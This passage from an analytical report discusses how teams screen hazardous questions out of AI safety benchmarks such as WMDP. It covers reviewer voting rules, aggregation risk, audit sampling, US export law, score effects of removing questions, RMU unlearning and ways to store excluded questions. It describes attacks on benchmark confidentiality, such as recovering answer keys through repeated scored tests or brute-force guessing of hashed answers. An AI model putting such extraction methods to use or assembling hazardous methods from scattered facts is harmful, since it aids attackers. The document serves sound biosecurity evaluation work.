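Adjudication can also be limited to the cases that a single first reader flags. *Audit of double reading and arbitration of long term follow up recalls* (Davis, Sharma and Del Voscovo, 2016) describes a hospital where a second doctor checked only the women whom the first wanted to recall, and a third settled disagreements. The third doctor sent 58 of 77 women back to routine follow-up. As in any confirmation review, nobody rechecked the women whom the first doctor had passed. Overturning many flags is an improvement only if those flags were wrong. In the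 guild's confirmation review, the two later readers overturn about half of the flags and release 1.6 hazards as a result.

Another option is to give more weight to flags for more serious harms. A single flag would then exclude a question if the alleged danger was catastrophic, but not if it was trivial. This follows from the exclusion threshold, because a flag with a 3.6% chance of being right justifies exclusion only if the harm is at least 27 times the loss. However, a reviewer who calls every danger catastrophic could then veto any question. The guild can guard against this by asking reviewers to name a specific harm under its rubric and by checking whether one person makes most of the severe claims.

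A question review could also separate an ordinary flag from an explicit veto. *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* cites an argument that a majority rule with veto power works better than a unanimity rule when some members have private reasons to oppose one of the options. Most flags would count towards a majority, and reviewers would keep the veto for questions they were sure would do serious harm if published.

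A team can also use different rules for different subjects, with tiers like those in BioTIER. Suppose the guild puts 200 of its questions, including 30 hazards, in a high-risk tier that covers bank vaults and common front doors. The other 800 questions include 20 hazards. If the guild uses a veto in the high-risk tier and a majority vote elsewhere, it misses 0.2 hazards in the high-risk tier and 2.1 among the other questions, and loses about 30 safe questions in total.

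The veto makes more sense in the high-risk tier because a missed hazard does more harm there and, since hazards are more common, a lone flag is more likely to be right. The threshold falls from 27 to 8 in the high-risk tier but rises to 55 in the other. The guild has to assign the tiers by subject before the review. Otherwise, a reviewer could move a question into the high-risk tier and again exclude it alone.

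## Checking the whole dataset before release

Under any voting rule, reviewers judge one question at a time, but someone with harmful intent can download all of them, so somebody has to read the finished dataset as a whole before the project publishes it. The project should also estimate how many hazardous questions its reviewers have missed. For a test on weapons, a lawyer has to confirm that the project may show the questions to its own reviewers and, much later, that it may publish them.

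### What a question-by-question review misses

Suppose the locksmiths' exam asks which common front-door lock has a part that can slip, which tool reaches that part, and how a locksmith can tell that it has moved. Each question is harmless enough to pass the guild's rubric, but the three answers together outline the silent method. This is aggregation risk, the risk that pieces of information do more harm together than separately.

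Tests of dangerous knowledge are especially likely to reveal more as a whole than their questions do individually, because their writers try to cover every stage of an attack. For example, each WMDP question on the components of a cyberweapon reveals little by itself, but a set that covers every component comes closer to describing the weapon. An attacker would still have to put the facts in the right order, but if the file labels each question with a stage of the attack, anyone can sort the questions into sequence.

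Some of the precautions that protect the drafts make aggregation harder to notice. When the guild divides its questions among subfields, the three questions about the slipping part may each go to a different pair of reviewers. Even a reviewer who sees all three may not connect them if shuffling has put them dozens of questions apart.

The file can also reveal details that reviewers have removed from individual questions. Rewriting one question to hide a tool setting doesn't help if another begins "With the tool at setting 4". The same number might also remain in a wrong answer option or in an explanation of why an answer is correct. Explanations need particular attention because they often contain more detail than the questions.

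A list of sources may be more useful to an attacker than the questions, because it leads to the full papers that the question writers chose. For their unlearning experiments, Li and colleagues gathered papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, that they had used to write WMDP's biology questions. A team with such a list should review it as strictly as the questions or keep it private.

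If the published exam runs from 1 to 200 with 15 numbers missing, readers can tell that the guild removed 15 questions, and the labels on either side of each gap may show what they were about. The guild can prevent this by reshuffling and renumbering the questions just before release.

### Reviewing the questions in clusters

Nobody can check every combination, because an exam of 200 questions contains 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three. The guild can instead cluster the questions by the criminal purpose they would serve, such as opening a front door quietly. A question can belong to several clusters. The exam's topic labels are a poor guide, since the three questions about the slipping part might come under products, tools and fault-finding.

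Two reviewers then take each cluster from the final file and write down as much of the method as they can, using only the material in that cluster. They compare what they wrote with the guild's private list of critical details. By this stage no single question should contain any of those details, so the reviewers are looking for details that a reader could work out from several answers.

If a cluster of questions reveals too much, removing the one whose answer is hardest to find elsewhere may be enough. Dropping the question about the tool would achieve little, because any trade catalogue lists the tool. A beginner would struggle to learn elsewhere how to tell that the part has moved, so the guild should remove or rewrite that question.

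An AI model can help with this review, just as it could help an attacker. Models can turn scattered public information into structured guidance that no single source contains, according to Just Security's article *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. A team can ask a model running on its own computers to reconstruct the method, once with the file and once without it. If the answer with the file is clearly better, the questions have supplied information the model lacked.

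### Estimating how many hazards remain

The guild can test its reviewers by secretly adding questions it already knows to be sensitive. If it adds 20 and the reviewers flag 16, the detection rate is 80%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from roughly 58% to 92% by the Wilson method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a proportion.

If the same reviewers found 40 genuine hazards among the real questions, a detection rate of 80% implies that they missed about 10. Across that interval, the number missed ranges from 3 or 4 (at 92%) to nearly 30 (at 58%). Catching 80 seeds out of 100 would narrow the interval to between 71% and 87%, but the guild would then need 100 sensitive questions to use as seeds.

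The guild could write new dangerous questions to use as seeds, which would create new hazards, or it could reuse questions that earlier reviewers removed. Reusing them is safer but probably makes the new reviewers look better than they are, because someone has already spotted the danger in every one. The guild also needs to mix in questions it knows to be safe, since a reviewer who flags everything will catch all 20 seeds. Before publication, it has to check the final file against its list of seeds.

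Two reviewers working separately can provide a similar estimate without seeds. If each finds 40 genuine hazards and 32 are the same, the first reviewer has caught 32 of the second's 40, or 80%. But this calculation omits hazards that neither reviewer can detect. With the blind spot the locksmiths shared in the earlier example, the overlap would give an estimated detection rate of 89% when the real rate is 80%.

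A different audit checks the questions that the guild has decided to keep. A panel that took no part in the first review reads a random sample of them. If it reads 300 and finds none that are sensitive, it still can't rule out a rate near 1%, because at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of drawing 300 safe questions (0.99^300 = 4.9%). For a sample of any size with no sensitive questions, the highest rate that can't be ruled out by this standard is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions read.

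That calculation assumes a panel that never misses a hazard. If the panel detects only 80% of hazards, the limit rises to 1.25%, or about 16 questions in a set the size of WMDP's biology section, which has 1,273. If it detects 58%, the limit is about 22 questions. These are upper limits, and the true number may be zero. But the higher limits are worth considering, because any hazards left after a careful review are likely to be the ones experts find hard to see.

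To be 95% sure that no more than one hazard remained among 1,273 questions, even a panel that never missed a hazard would have to read about 990 of them. Sampling is therefore much better for detecting a poor review than for confirming a good one. For example, the WMDP team could have used a sample to test its decision not to cross-check the cybersecurity questions. Two experts reading 300 of them would have given 600 verdicts, compared with at least 4,450 for a full cross-check. Li and colleagues do not mention seeding or a fresh sample in their account of the screening.

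If the fresh panel finds a hazard, the guild should delete it, work out why the first reviewers missed it, recheck the rest of its cluster, and draw a new sample.

### What US export law covers

US law restricts the export of some technical information as well as goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items. The EAR apply to proprietary information about producing certain pathogens and toxins, according to *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, an article by Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) on the legal website Lawfare. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military technology, including biological agents designed or modified for military use.

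Both sets of regulations have exclusions that matter for a test. The ITAR exclude information in the public domain and general scientific principles "commonly taught in schools, colleges, and universities" (eCFR, *§ 120.33 Technical data*). The EAR exclude unclassified information that is "published", meaning available to the public without restrictions on passing it on (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*). Posting information on an open website counts as publishing it. Sending a dataset to co-authors, journal reviewers or researchers doing fundamental research also counts if the sender intends the dataset to become public once accepted.

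The ITAR exclusion is narrower. Just Security's article explains that it depends on specific channels, such as bookshops and public libraries, so information can qualify for exclusion under the EAR but not under the ITAR. But the University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)*, a short guide for researchers, also counts websites that anyone can visit. A team that plans to rely on this exclusion needs a lawyer's opinion.

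A test drawn from published papers will often fall within the exclusions, but it is less certain that its drafts do, because it is hard to say that a team intends to publish a question when it has asked reviewers whether to withhold it. Just Security also argues that an AI model can create new controlled information by combining public facts. A group of test questions could raise the same problem, so the lawyer should see the whole set as well as the individual questions.

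### How the law can narrow the reviewer pool

Sharing drafts can break the law even if no file leaves the country, because the deemed-export rule counts showing controlled information to a foreign national in the United States as an export. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The legal news site JD Supra explains that the ITAR treats it as an export to every country where the person has ever held either status. US permanent residents are exempt from the rule.

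SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from a US national laboratory, lists visual inspection and conversation among the ways of releasing information, so a read-only viewing system doesn't avoid a deemed export.

| Reviewer in the United States | If the question is controlled under the EAR | If the question is controlled under the ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen or permanent resident | No licence | No licence |
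| Citizen of a country in the Australia Group, 43 members that cooperate against chemical and biological weapons | Often no licence for biological information | State Department authorisation |
| Citizen of another country | Usually a BIS licence | State Department authorisation |

Bloomfield and colleagues say that a first licence can take a month or more, although both agencies can grant authorisations that cover named people for several years. The delay matters most in small subfields. Suppose only six people can properly judge a group of virology questions, and four of them are foreign nationals. If the questions contain ITAR-controlled information and the project can't wait for authorisation, only two reviewers remain. If one of them wrote the questions, a two-person cross-check would need someone from a neighbouring field.

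The first legal check therefore has to come before any foreign reviewer opens the file. Lawyers can't do it alone, because recognising controlled information takes technical knowledge. One solution is for US experts to sort the questions first and pass on only those the lawyers have cleared. The WMDP paper has authors at institutions in India and Japan, but Li and colleagues don't say whether lawyers checked the sharing of drafts as well as the final publication. The lawyers may have checked both, and the exclusions may have covered most of the questions.

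### Requests for change and the agencies' actions

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that rules meant to prevent biological weapons may be making them more likely. AI companies often test a new model within weeks, and many of the best biosecurity experts are foreign. A company can wait for a licence, test with US staff only, or risk penalties. The article proposes official guidance, faster decisions and a narrow exemption for approved organisations, which would screen their staff, keep records and submit to audits. It doesn't propose abolishing the controls, because they also give companies a reason to find out what their models might reveal.

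This argument is stronger for companies testing unreleased models than for teams writing a public dataset. A company's confidential test results generally can't count as published, while a dataset on its way to publication might. A dataset team can also usually wait a month. But a small academic team is less likely to have an export lawyer, and may leave out foreign reviewers to be safe.

OpenAI asked for broader relief in October 2025. In a submission to the White House, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), proposed that the two agencies either issue general authorisations for exports and deemed exports in safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, or confirm that companies don't need authorisation.

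In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to AI models. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes a letter of 12 June that required the AI developer Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

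Two weeks later the department exempted those employees and some trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos. The broadcaster DW reported that the department withdrew the controls altogether the following week, after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks. Mayer Brown calls a licence requirement for every foreign person in the world unprecedented, and one of Anthropic's customers challenged the requirement in court. The dispute was about models, not test questions, but it shows how suddenly the foreign reviewers a project depends on could lose access.

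A later BIS rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect in November. Its official summary lists no exemption for safety testing. In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Khawam and Schnabel (2026) recommend that US companies vet staff according to risk so they can keep recruiting abroad. A test project could vet its reviewers the same way, but it would still need any licence the law requires.

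### Legal permission and safety

Unclassified information that anyone can download generally falls outside the EAR, however dangerous it is. The definition of "published" makes exceptions for some encryption software and for files that a computer-controlled machine can use directly to make guns or certain gun parts, but not for biology.

The law can also be stricter than the reviewers. A trivial detail about producing a listed toxin might need a licence even if every expert considers it harmless. A project therefore needs both expert and legal approval.

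### After release

A team can take its dataset offline, but it can't recall downloaded copies. When WMDP shrank by 489 questions, anyone who had downloaded the first version still had the removed questions. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, makes the same point about AI models whose weights are public.

Deleting a question from a published dataset can draw attention to it, because anyone with both versions can compare them. If the guild changes nothing else, burglars can use the comparison to find the sensitive question. The guild can make the deletion less obvious by waiting for a routine update that also removes weak or outdated questions. But waiting leaves the hazard online for longer, so it makes sense only if many people already have the file.

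The guild should set dates for re-review before it publishes, perhaps six months after release and then every year. It should re-review sooner after some events, such as a discovery that makes a difficult step easy or a new public test that fills a gap in one of its clusters. The law also changes, and the US government has amended the EAR's definition of "published" three times since adopting the current version in June 2016. A re-review can stop new downloads and keep any mistakes it finds out of the next version, but it can't undo the release.

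Outsiders will sometimes notice a hazard first, and they need a private way to report it because a public comment explaining why a question is dangerous could do more harm than the question itself. The guild should publish a contact address, promise a reply by a fixed deadline, and decide in advance who can take the file offline while reviewers consider the report.

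## What exclusion does to the benchmark's scientific value

Removing sensitive questions changes what a test measures. Reviewers remove questions because of what the questions reveal, so the test mainly loses questions about the knowledge its creators most wanted to measure. The published version may cover some topics thinly and be easier or harder than the draft. Its scores may also reflect general knowledge of the subject more than dangerous ability.

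### How removal changes a score

Suppose 20 of the guild's 200 questions are about silent opening, and the guild removes 15 questions, 12 of them on that topic. Two AI models each answer 80% of the ordinary locksmithing questions correctly. Model X does equally well on silent opening, but Model Y gets only 30% of those questions right, little better than guessing.

| Invented locksmithing exam | Questions | Model X | Model Y | Gap |
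|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 200 | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| Published, if the 8 remaining questions on silent opening are typical | 185 | 80% | 77.8% | 2.2 points |
| Published, if Model Y does as well as Model X on those 8 | 185 | 80% | 80% | None |

The guild removes only 7.5% of its questions, but this eliminates at least half of the gap between the models. Removing 15 questions at random would have left the gap at about 5 points. The last row may be closer to what happens in practice, because reviewers remove questions about critical details and keep those about principles, which a model with good general knowledge can answer.

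Scores on the thinned topic also become less precise. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n]

A score of 50% has a margin of error of 22 points either way on 20 questions and 35 points on 8. Meta reports margins of about 2 points for WMDP's 1,273 biology questions and more than 4 points for its 408 chemistry questions. The smallest chemistry topic has 15 questions, so a score of 50% on it would have a margin of 25 points.

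Reviewers excluded 122 biology questions as sensitive, but Li and colleagues don't say which topics the questions came from. One topic, "expanding access", covers knowledge that could make pathogens easier to obtain and has 135 published questions. If reviewers removed questions in proportion to each topic's size, this topic lost about 9% of its questions. If all 122 came from this topic, it lost 47%. The difference matters a great deal to anyone using the benchmark to study access to pathogens.

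Even a full count of removed questions would understate the loss, because the WMDP team decided during planning not to write further questions on releasing pandemic pathogens.

### Sensitive questions are not always harder

Results from SecureBio, which tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, suggest that removing the most sensitive questions from a test doesn't necessarily make it easier. The model scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which leaves out overtly hazardous material, and 64.7% on a similar test about pathogens that an expert panel considered especially worrying. The more sensitive test was not the harder one for this model, though the comparison isn't clean because only the virology test includes images.

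Leaving out the most dangerous questions can make a test more useful, because models refuse fewer of the questions that remain. In SecureBio's pathogen test, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. SecureBio can score a model on the questions it answered, but those may be easier or harder than the ones it refused. By contrast, only one of the four models Meta tested on WMDP refused any questions, and it refused 0.6% of those on biology and 1.7% of those on chemistry.

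### WMDP's test on the removed questions

Li and colleagues used the 122 removed questions to check whether the public ones were a good substitute. They tested Zephyr-7B, a small model with public weights, on both sets before and after applying unlearning.

Their unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), changes a model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. RMU trains the model further to minimise a total loss with two parts:

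total loss = distance from a random target on hazardous text + α × distance from the original model on ordinary text

The first term pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a large random vector, which makes them hard for later layers to use. The second term keeps the activations for ordinary text close to their original values, and α sets the weight of this term. For biology, the hazardous text consisted of research papers, including those on which WMDP's questions are based, and the ordinary text came from Wikipedia. The model did not train on the questions themselves.

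Unlearning lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the public biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%. Li and colleagues plot the private scores and describe them as similar to the public scores before and after unlearning. They conclude that WMDP is a "reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge".

The private score dropped from near 60% when the public score fell sharply, which is evidence in favour of using WMDP to check unlearning. If the private score had stayed near 60%, a developer could have used WMDP to certify a model that still had the more dangerous knowledge.

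### How much the similar scores prove

The private set is small, so its scores are imprecise. If we treat its questions as a sample of all the sensitive biology questions that experts might have written, the margin of error is about 8.5 points either way before unlearning and 8.2 points afterwards. Even if the public and private scores before unlearning were identical, the true gap could be almost 9 points in either direction once we include the uncertainty in the public score. Reducing the private set's margin to 3 points would take nearly 1,000 sensitive questions. No team should write that many dangerous questions just to measure the gap more precisely, so most private sets will give only a rough estimate of it.

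Li and colleagues also applied RMU to two larger models. Yi-34B's public biology score fell from 75.3% to 30.7%, and Mixtral-8x7B's fell from 74.8% to 34.0%. But they report results on the private set only for Zephyr-7B. Results from one small model can't show whether scores on the two sets would also match for a stronger model, which might answer many more of the removed questions correctly.

We would also expect similar scores if many of the removed questions were much like the public ones. Because nobody reviewed the flags, the private set probably contains some safe questions. Suppose half of the 122 were no more hazardous than the public questions, and Zephyr-7B scored 10 points lower on the other half. Its private score would be only 5 points lower than its public score, a gap too small for this experiment to detect reliably.

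Another problem with the scores after unlearning is that RMU also damaged harmless knowledge. Li and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B on MMLU, a general knowledge test that includes virology and college biology. Diamant and colleagues later applied RMU to the same model and tested it on their 100 safe biology questions.

| Questions given to Zephyr-7B | Before RMU | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP's public biology questions | 63.7% | 31.2% |
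| WMDP's 122 removed biology questions | Similar to public | Similar to public |
| Virology questions in MMLU | 52.4% | 25.9% |
| College biology questions in MMLU | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| Diamant and colleagues' safe biology questions | 98% | 47% |

Zephyr-7B kept most of its knowledge of college biology but lost nearly all of its knowledge of virology, including harmless facts. Its score on a set of safe virology questions would therefore have fallen along with its public WMDP score, just as its score on the private set did. The experiment shows that the public and private questions cover closely related subjects, but not that a public score can separate dangerous from harmless knowledge within those subjects.

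The choice of training papers may also be part of why the two scores fell together. If some of the removed questions came from the same papers as the public ones, RMU would have suppressed the answers to both. Li and colleagues don't say how many papers the two sets shared.

A stronger experiment would test many models on both sets and check whether the public score still predicts the private score after controlling for general biology knowledge. Without that control, the two scores would probably rise together because better models do better on almost everything. The models trained for *Deep Ignorance* with and without dual-use biology texts would be good candidates, because they differ greatly in dual-use biology knowledge but have similar general abilities.

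### What a public score says about real risk

Most recent models do well on WMDP. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 risk report, tested 18 models on the biology questions, with scores ranging from 71.6% for Llama 3.1 8B to 87.7% for OpenAI's o4-mini. Meta's 2026 results for four other models fall within this range. In chemistry, the highest score in the Shanghai report was 79.4%, by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the highest in Meta's results was 76.5%, by Llama 4 Maverick.

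In a 2025 study of AI models' biological knowledge by Dev and colleagues at RAND, a policy research organisation, all 18 models beat the human experts' biology score of 60.5%. The study also reports an expert score of 43.3% for chemistry. Each score comes from only two experts, who had up to a week and no outside resources. Two people are unlikely to be specialists in every topic that WMDP covers, so a model that beats them hasn't necessarily beaten the best expert on each question.

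The Shanghai report takes the high scores as a sign that hazardous biological knowledge could be readily accessible through leading models. This goes further than the evidence allows, because WMDP's reviewers had already removed the questions they considered sensitive. The report is more cautious when it describes such tests as proxies that can show when a fuller assessment is needed. It also lists lack of access to more hazardous private datasets as a limitation.

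The same report contains good evidence that a WMDP score is a poor guide to practical ability. Llama 3.1 405B scored 85.1% on WMDP's biology questions, only 2.6 points below o4-mini. On BioLP-Bench, where a model has to find the mistake that would make a laboratory procedure fail, Llama scored 12.0% and o4-mini scored 45.1%.

Ho and Berg's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025) says WMDP tests hazardous knowledge "in textbook-like fashion", possibly because its creators were mainly interested in unlearning. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, whose authors include an adviser to WMDP, also says the benchmark concentrates on theory. This emphasis appears to come mainly from WMDP's design, but screening may have strengthened it, since experts are more likely to flag a practical detail than a general principle.

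A test can leave out overtly hazardous material and still cover practical skills. Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative than WMDP because it covers know-how that laboratory workers gain through experience. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than any expert who took the test. But practical questions like these may reveal too much to be made available for public download.

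Like Li and colleagues, Ho and Berg find a low score reassuring and a high score ambiguous. Excluding sensitive questions makes a low score less reassuring, because a model that does badly on the published questions might still answer the removed ones correctly. WMDP's experiment addresses this worry directly, but only for Zephyr-7B.

Even if the removed questions were put back, a high score would still be ambiguous, because building a biological weapon also takes equipment and hands-on skill, which no set of written questions can measure. Studies of people using AI models can get closer to measuring the actual risk. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* finds that models substantially helped novices with biology tasks on a computer, and recommends such studies alongside benchmarks. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) reviews hundreds of papers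 on AI and biosecurity, focusing mainly on the gap between test scores and real-world risk.

### Faults that screening didn't cause

A team can identify the effects of screening by testing the same models on both the full draft and the published version of the benchmark. If a fault is equally bad in both versions, screening didn't cause it.

Models can often pick the right answer without reading the question, a fault that probably comes from the multiple-choice format. *Deep Ignorance* gave three models only the four answer options for each WMDP biology question, and they chose correctly between 50% and 55% of the time. All three were right on 405 questions, or 32% of the set, compared with about 20 expected from random guessing. Always choosing the longest option gives a score of 46%.

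Memorising the published test is unlikely to explain all of this. Llama 3.3 70B scored the highest of the three models without the questions, at 54.7%, and its reported knowledge cutoff is before WMDP's release.

These shortcuts also distort comparisons between models. *Deep Ignorance* compared a model trained on ordinary data with one trained on data strictly filtered to remove dual-use biology.

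| WMDP biology questions | Ordinary model | Filtered model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 12.9 points |
| The 405 that models answered from the options alone | 73.3% | 49.1% | 24.2 points |
| The other 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% | 8.5 points |

Leaving out the 405 shortcut questions reduces the apparent effect of filtering by about a third. However, the filtered model also did much worse on those questions, so a model probably needs some knowledge of biology even to recognise which option sounds right.

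Shortcuts could also explain the similar scores in the experiment on the 122 questions. If the same people wrote the public and private questions in the same style, models may have used the same clues to guess the answers in both sets. Li and colleagues could check this by giving models only the answer options from the private set.

Screening can also create new clues to the correct answer. If the guild replaces a precise tool setting with a vague description in the correct option but leaves precise numbers in the wrong ones, a model can pick the correct option because it is the only vague one. A team should therefore repeat the options-only check after any rewriting.

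Another common problem is saturation, which occurs when most models score so highly that a test no longer separates them. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, studied this at RAND with item response theory, a way to estimate both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model. A common version for questions with four options is:

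chance of a correct answer = 0.25 + 0.75 ÷ [1 + e^(−a × (θ − b))]

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. When every model's *θ* is far above *b*, all of them answer correctly and the question provides almost no information about which is best.

Ellison and colleagues found that many tasks in dual-use biology tests no longer provide useful information. Recent improvements were concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter for real-world risk. If reviewers mostly remove these difficult tasks, the published test will saturate sooner and miss those improvements. A team can check for this by comparing the difficulty of the questions it removed with that of the questions it kept.

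Reviewers removed only about 7% of WMDP's biology questions, probably too few to affect the overall score much. Even if a model scored 10 points lower on the removed questions, adding them back would lower its overall score by less than 1 point.

| Fault in WMDP | Likely role of screening |
|---|---|
| Little about releasing pandemic pathogens | Direct cause, through a planning decision |
| Unknown losses within each biology topic | Direct cause, but no figures by topic |
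| 405 biology questions that models can answer from the options | Probably none |
| Emphasis on theory over practical skill | Probably minor |
| Little separation between the best models | Probably minor |

### What a project should report

A project should publish how many questions it drafted, removed and kept in each topic. Narrow topic labels could show an attacker where the dangerous material lies, so small topics may need to be combined. The guild might report, without mentioning silent opening, that it removed 12 of 60 questions about "methods of entry". It should also name the broad areas it decided not to write about, if that is safe.

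The project should then test several models on both the draft and the published version, and report scores for each broad topic, because a large loss in one topic can disappear in the overall average. The models should come from different developers and vary in strength, because a weak model may be guessing on both versions and a very strong one may answer nearly everything correctly.

The project should also report each model's exact score on the published questions and on the removed ones, with the number of questions, the margin of error and the refusal rate. If the private set is large enough, it can report separate scores for questions that every reviewer flagged and questions that only one flagged. This would show whether mistaken flags are hiding a difference between sensitive and safe questions.

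Besides the public and removed questions, an unlearning experiment needs a set of safe questions that match the removed ones in subject and difficulty. If scores on all three sets fall together, the method has removed knowledge of the whole subject. If scores fell more on the public and removed questions than on the safe ones, that would be much better evidence that the public test tracks hazardous knowledge.

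Users of a benchmark can rarely fill these gaps themselves. But Li and colleagues could publish a breakdown of the 122 removed questions by broad topic, the number of chemistry questions removed, and the private scores of Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B without revealing the text of any question.

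## Storing and using the excluded questions

After the review, a project still has copies of the questions it excluded. It can destroy them, keep them as a private set, share them with vetted evaluators, run them on other people's models and return only the scores, or publish them in an altered form.

### Five choices

Destroying the questions costs almost nothing and gives the best protection against theft, as long as the project also deletes the backups, emails and reviewers' notes. But afterwards the project can't restore a safe question it excluded by mistake, or use the destroyed questions to test new reviewers.

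A small private set may not be worth the risk of keeping. A score on the guild's 15 excluded questions would have a margin of error of about 25 points either way, so the guild could reasonably destroy them after giving their authors time to object. For WMDP's 122 excluded biology questions, the margin is about 9 points, which is small enough for a rough comparison with the public questions.

A private set is easiest to protect if the project tests only models it can run on its own computers, because testing a company's closed model means sending the company the questions. Marshall and colleagues ran each of BioTIER's 542 prompts ten times on each of 52 models, many of them closed, for a total of about 280,000 submissions. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) warns that private questions may leak into later training despite contracts and systems that keep no logs.

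That paper describes a way to test a model without revealing the questions to the company or the model to the tester. The tester prepares the questions using a mock version of the model's interface. The company and the tester then send the model and the questions over encrypted connections to an enclave, a sealed part of a computer that encrypts the data it processes, and the test runs there. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot of this kind, testing a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks with partners including the Singapore AI Safety Institute and MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks. The method needs special hardware and the company's cooperation, and it is too new for anyone to know how well it will work for the largest models.

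A project can also run the test for other developers without giving them the file. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents protect private information on computer screens, handles its private set this way. Its creators return only overall scores, and their policy is to run the test only if the model's host can adequately guarantee that it won't keep or misuse the material.

Even an overall score can reveal answers. A dishonest developer could record the guild's four-option questions as they reach its model, then ask for a second test with one answer changed and see whether the score rises, falls or stays the same. At most two such retests reveal which option is marked correct for that question. Bricman describes a similar attack on any system that discloses only the number of correct answers. The guild can limit the number of tests and round the scores. On a set of 122 questions,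 one answer changes the score by 0.8 percentage points, so rounding to the nearest 5 points would usually hide the change.

| Choice | Who can check the results | Who could leak the questions | Main running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy them | Nobody | Anyone who remembers them | Almost none |
| Keep a private set | The project's staff | Staff, and companies whose closed models they test | Secure storage |
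| Share with vetted evaluators | Staff and approved evaluators | Staff and approved evaluators | Vetting, agreements and secure transfer |
| Run them for others | Staff, while others see only scores | Staff, and companies hosting the tested models | Staff and computing time for each test |
| Publish an altered version | Anyone, but only for the altered version | Staff, or anyone who can undo the changes | Alteration and a new sensitivity review |

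Sharing the excluded questions with other researchers is the best way to check the results short of publishing the questions, because those researchers can read them and repeat the test. The project can make leaks easier to trace by giving each recipient slightly different wording, but it can't take back what a recipient has passed on.

### How Hashmarks works

Bricman's Hashmarks scheme publishes readable questions but disguises the answers, much as a website disguises stored passwords. It uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a string of characters. The same text always produces the same string, but there is no practical way to work backwards from the string to the text. The scheme has four steps:

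1. Each expert writes questions and answers, hashes each answer together with its question, and sends the questions and hashes to an auditor.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions, without the hashes. The experts answer the ones they can, leave the rest blank, and hash their new answers in the same way.
3. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered or on which their hashes differ.
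4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions with their hashes.

To test a model, a developer asks it one of the questions and calculates:

hash of (question + model's answer)

If the hash of the model's answer matches the published hash, the answer is right. If it doesn't, the developer learns only that this answer is wrong. The auditor never sees a readable answer, so nobody can steal a complete answer key from the auditor's computer. The third step also provides a quality review, because experts who agree produce identical hashes, but it doesn't provide a sensitivity review.

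Hashing works only for answers that everyone would write exactly the same way, since "3 mm" and "3mm" produce unrelated hashes. Bricman therefore recommends "obscure, yet unambiguous" answers, such as the standard name of a chemical. This rules out most questions that ask for an explanation or a judgement.

The answers must be obscure because an attacker can hash one guess after another until a hash matches. Bricman defends against this by using a deliberately slow hash function. With one suggested setting, each guess takes about a minute on one core of an ordinary processor. Hashing the question along with the answer also forces the attacker to start again for every question.

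This gives almost no protection to a multiple-choice test. An attacker could try all four options for one question in four minutes, and for all 122 of WMDP's excluded biology questions in about eight hours. If the answer were one of 10,000 known chemical names, trying them all would take a week on one core but less than two hours on a hundred cores.

An AI model can shorten the search by ranking the guesses. If the right answer is among its top hundred, the attacker needs at most 100 minutes on one core. Bricman argues that such a model can already partly answer the question, and that the scheme only has to make guessing less attractive than other ways of getting the information. But an attacker with a hundred plausible answers may lack only a way to tell which one is right, and the hash provides it. Guessing will also get faster as models and computers improve, and nobody can withdraw a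 hash once it is published.

Hashing the answer doesn't remove a hazard in the question itself. Even with the answer hidden, burglars would learn from the guild's Question C that the silent method exists and which lock is vulnerable. Bricman adds that visibly hiding an answer may encourage people to look for it.

Bricman suggests mixing the sensitive questions with many less sensitive ones so that attackers waste effort. But this makes the score harder to interpret. If 10% of the questions concern serious hazards, a model could score 90% without answering any of them, or 10% by answering only those. Another idea is to encrypt later questions so that only someone who can answer the earlier ones can read them, but this would draw attention to the questions that remain visible.

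Outsiders also cannot confirm the score a developer reports. A company could hide a high score to avoid regulation, or claim a perfect one to impress customers. Bricman hopes that zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods of proving a statement without revealing the data behind it, will eventually solve this problem.

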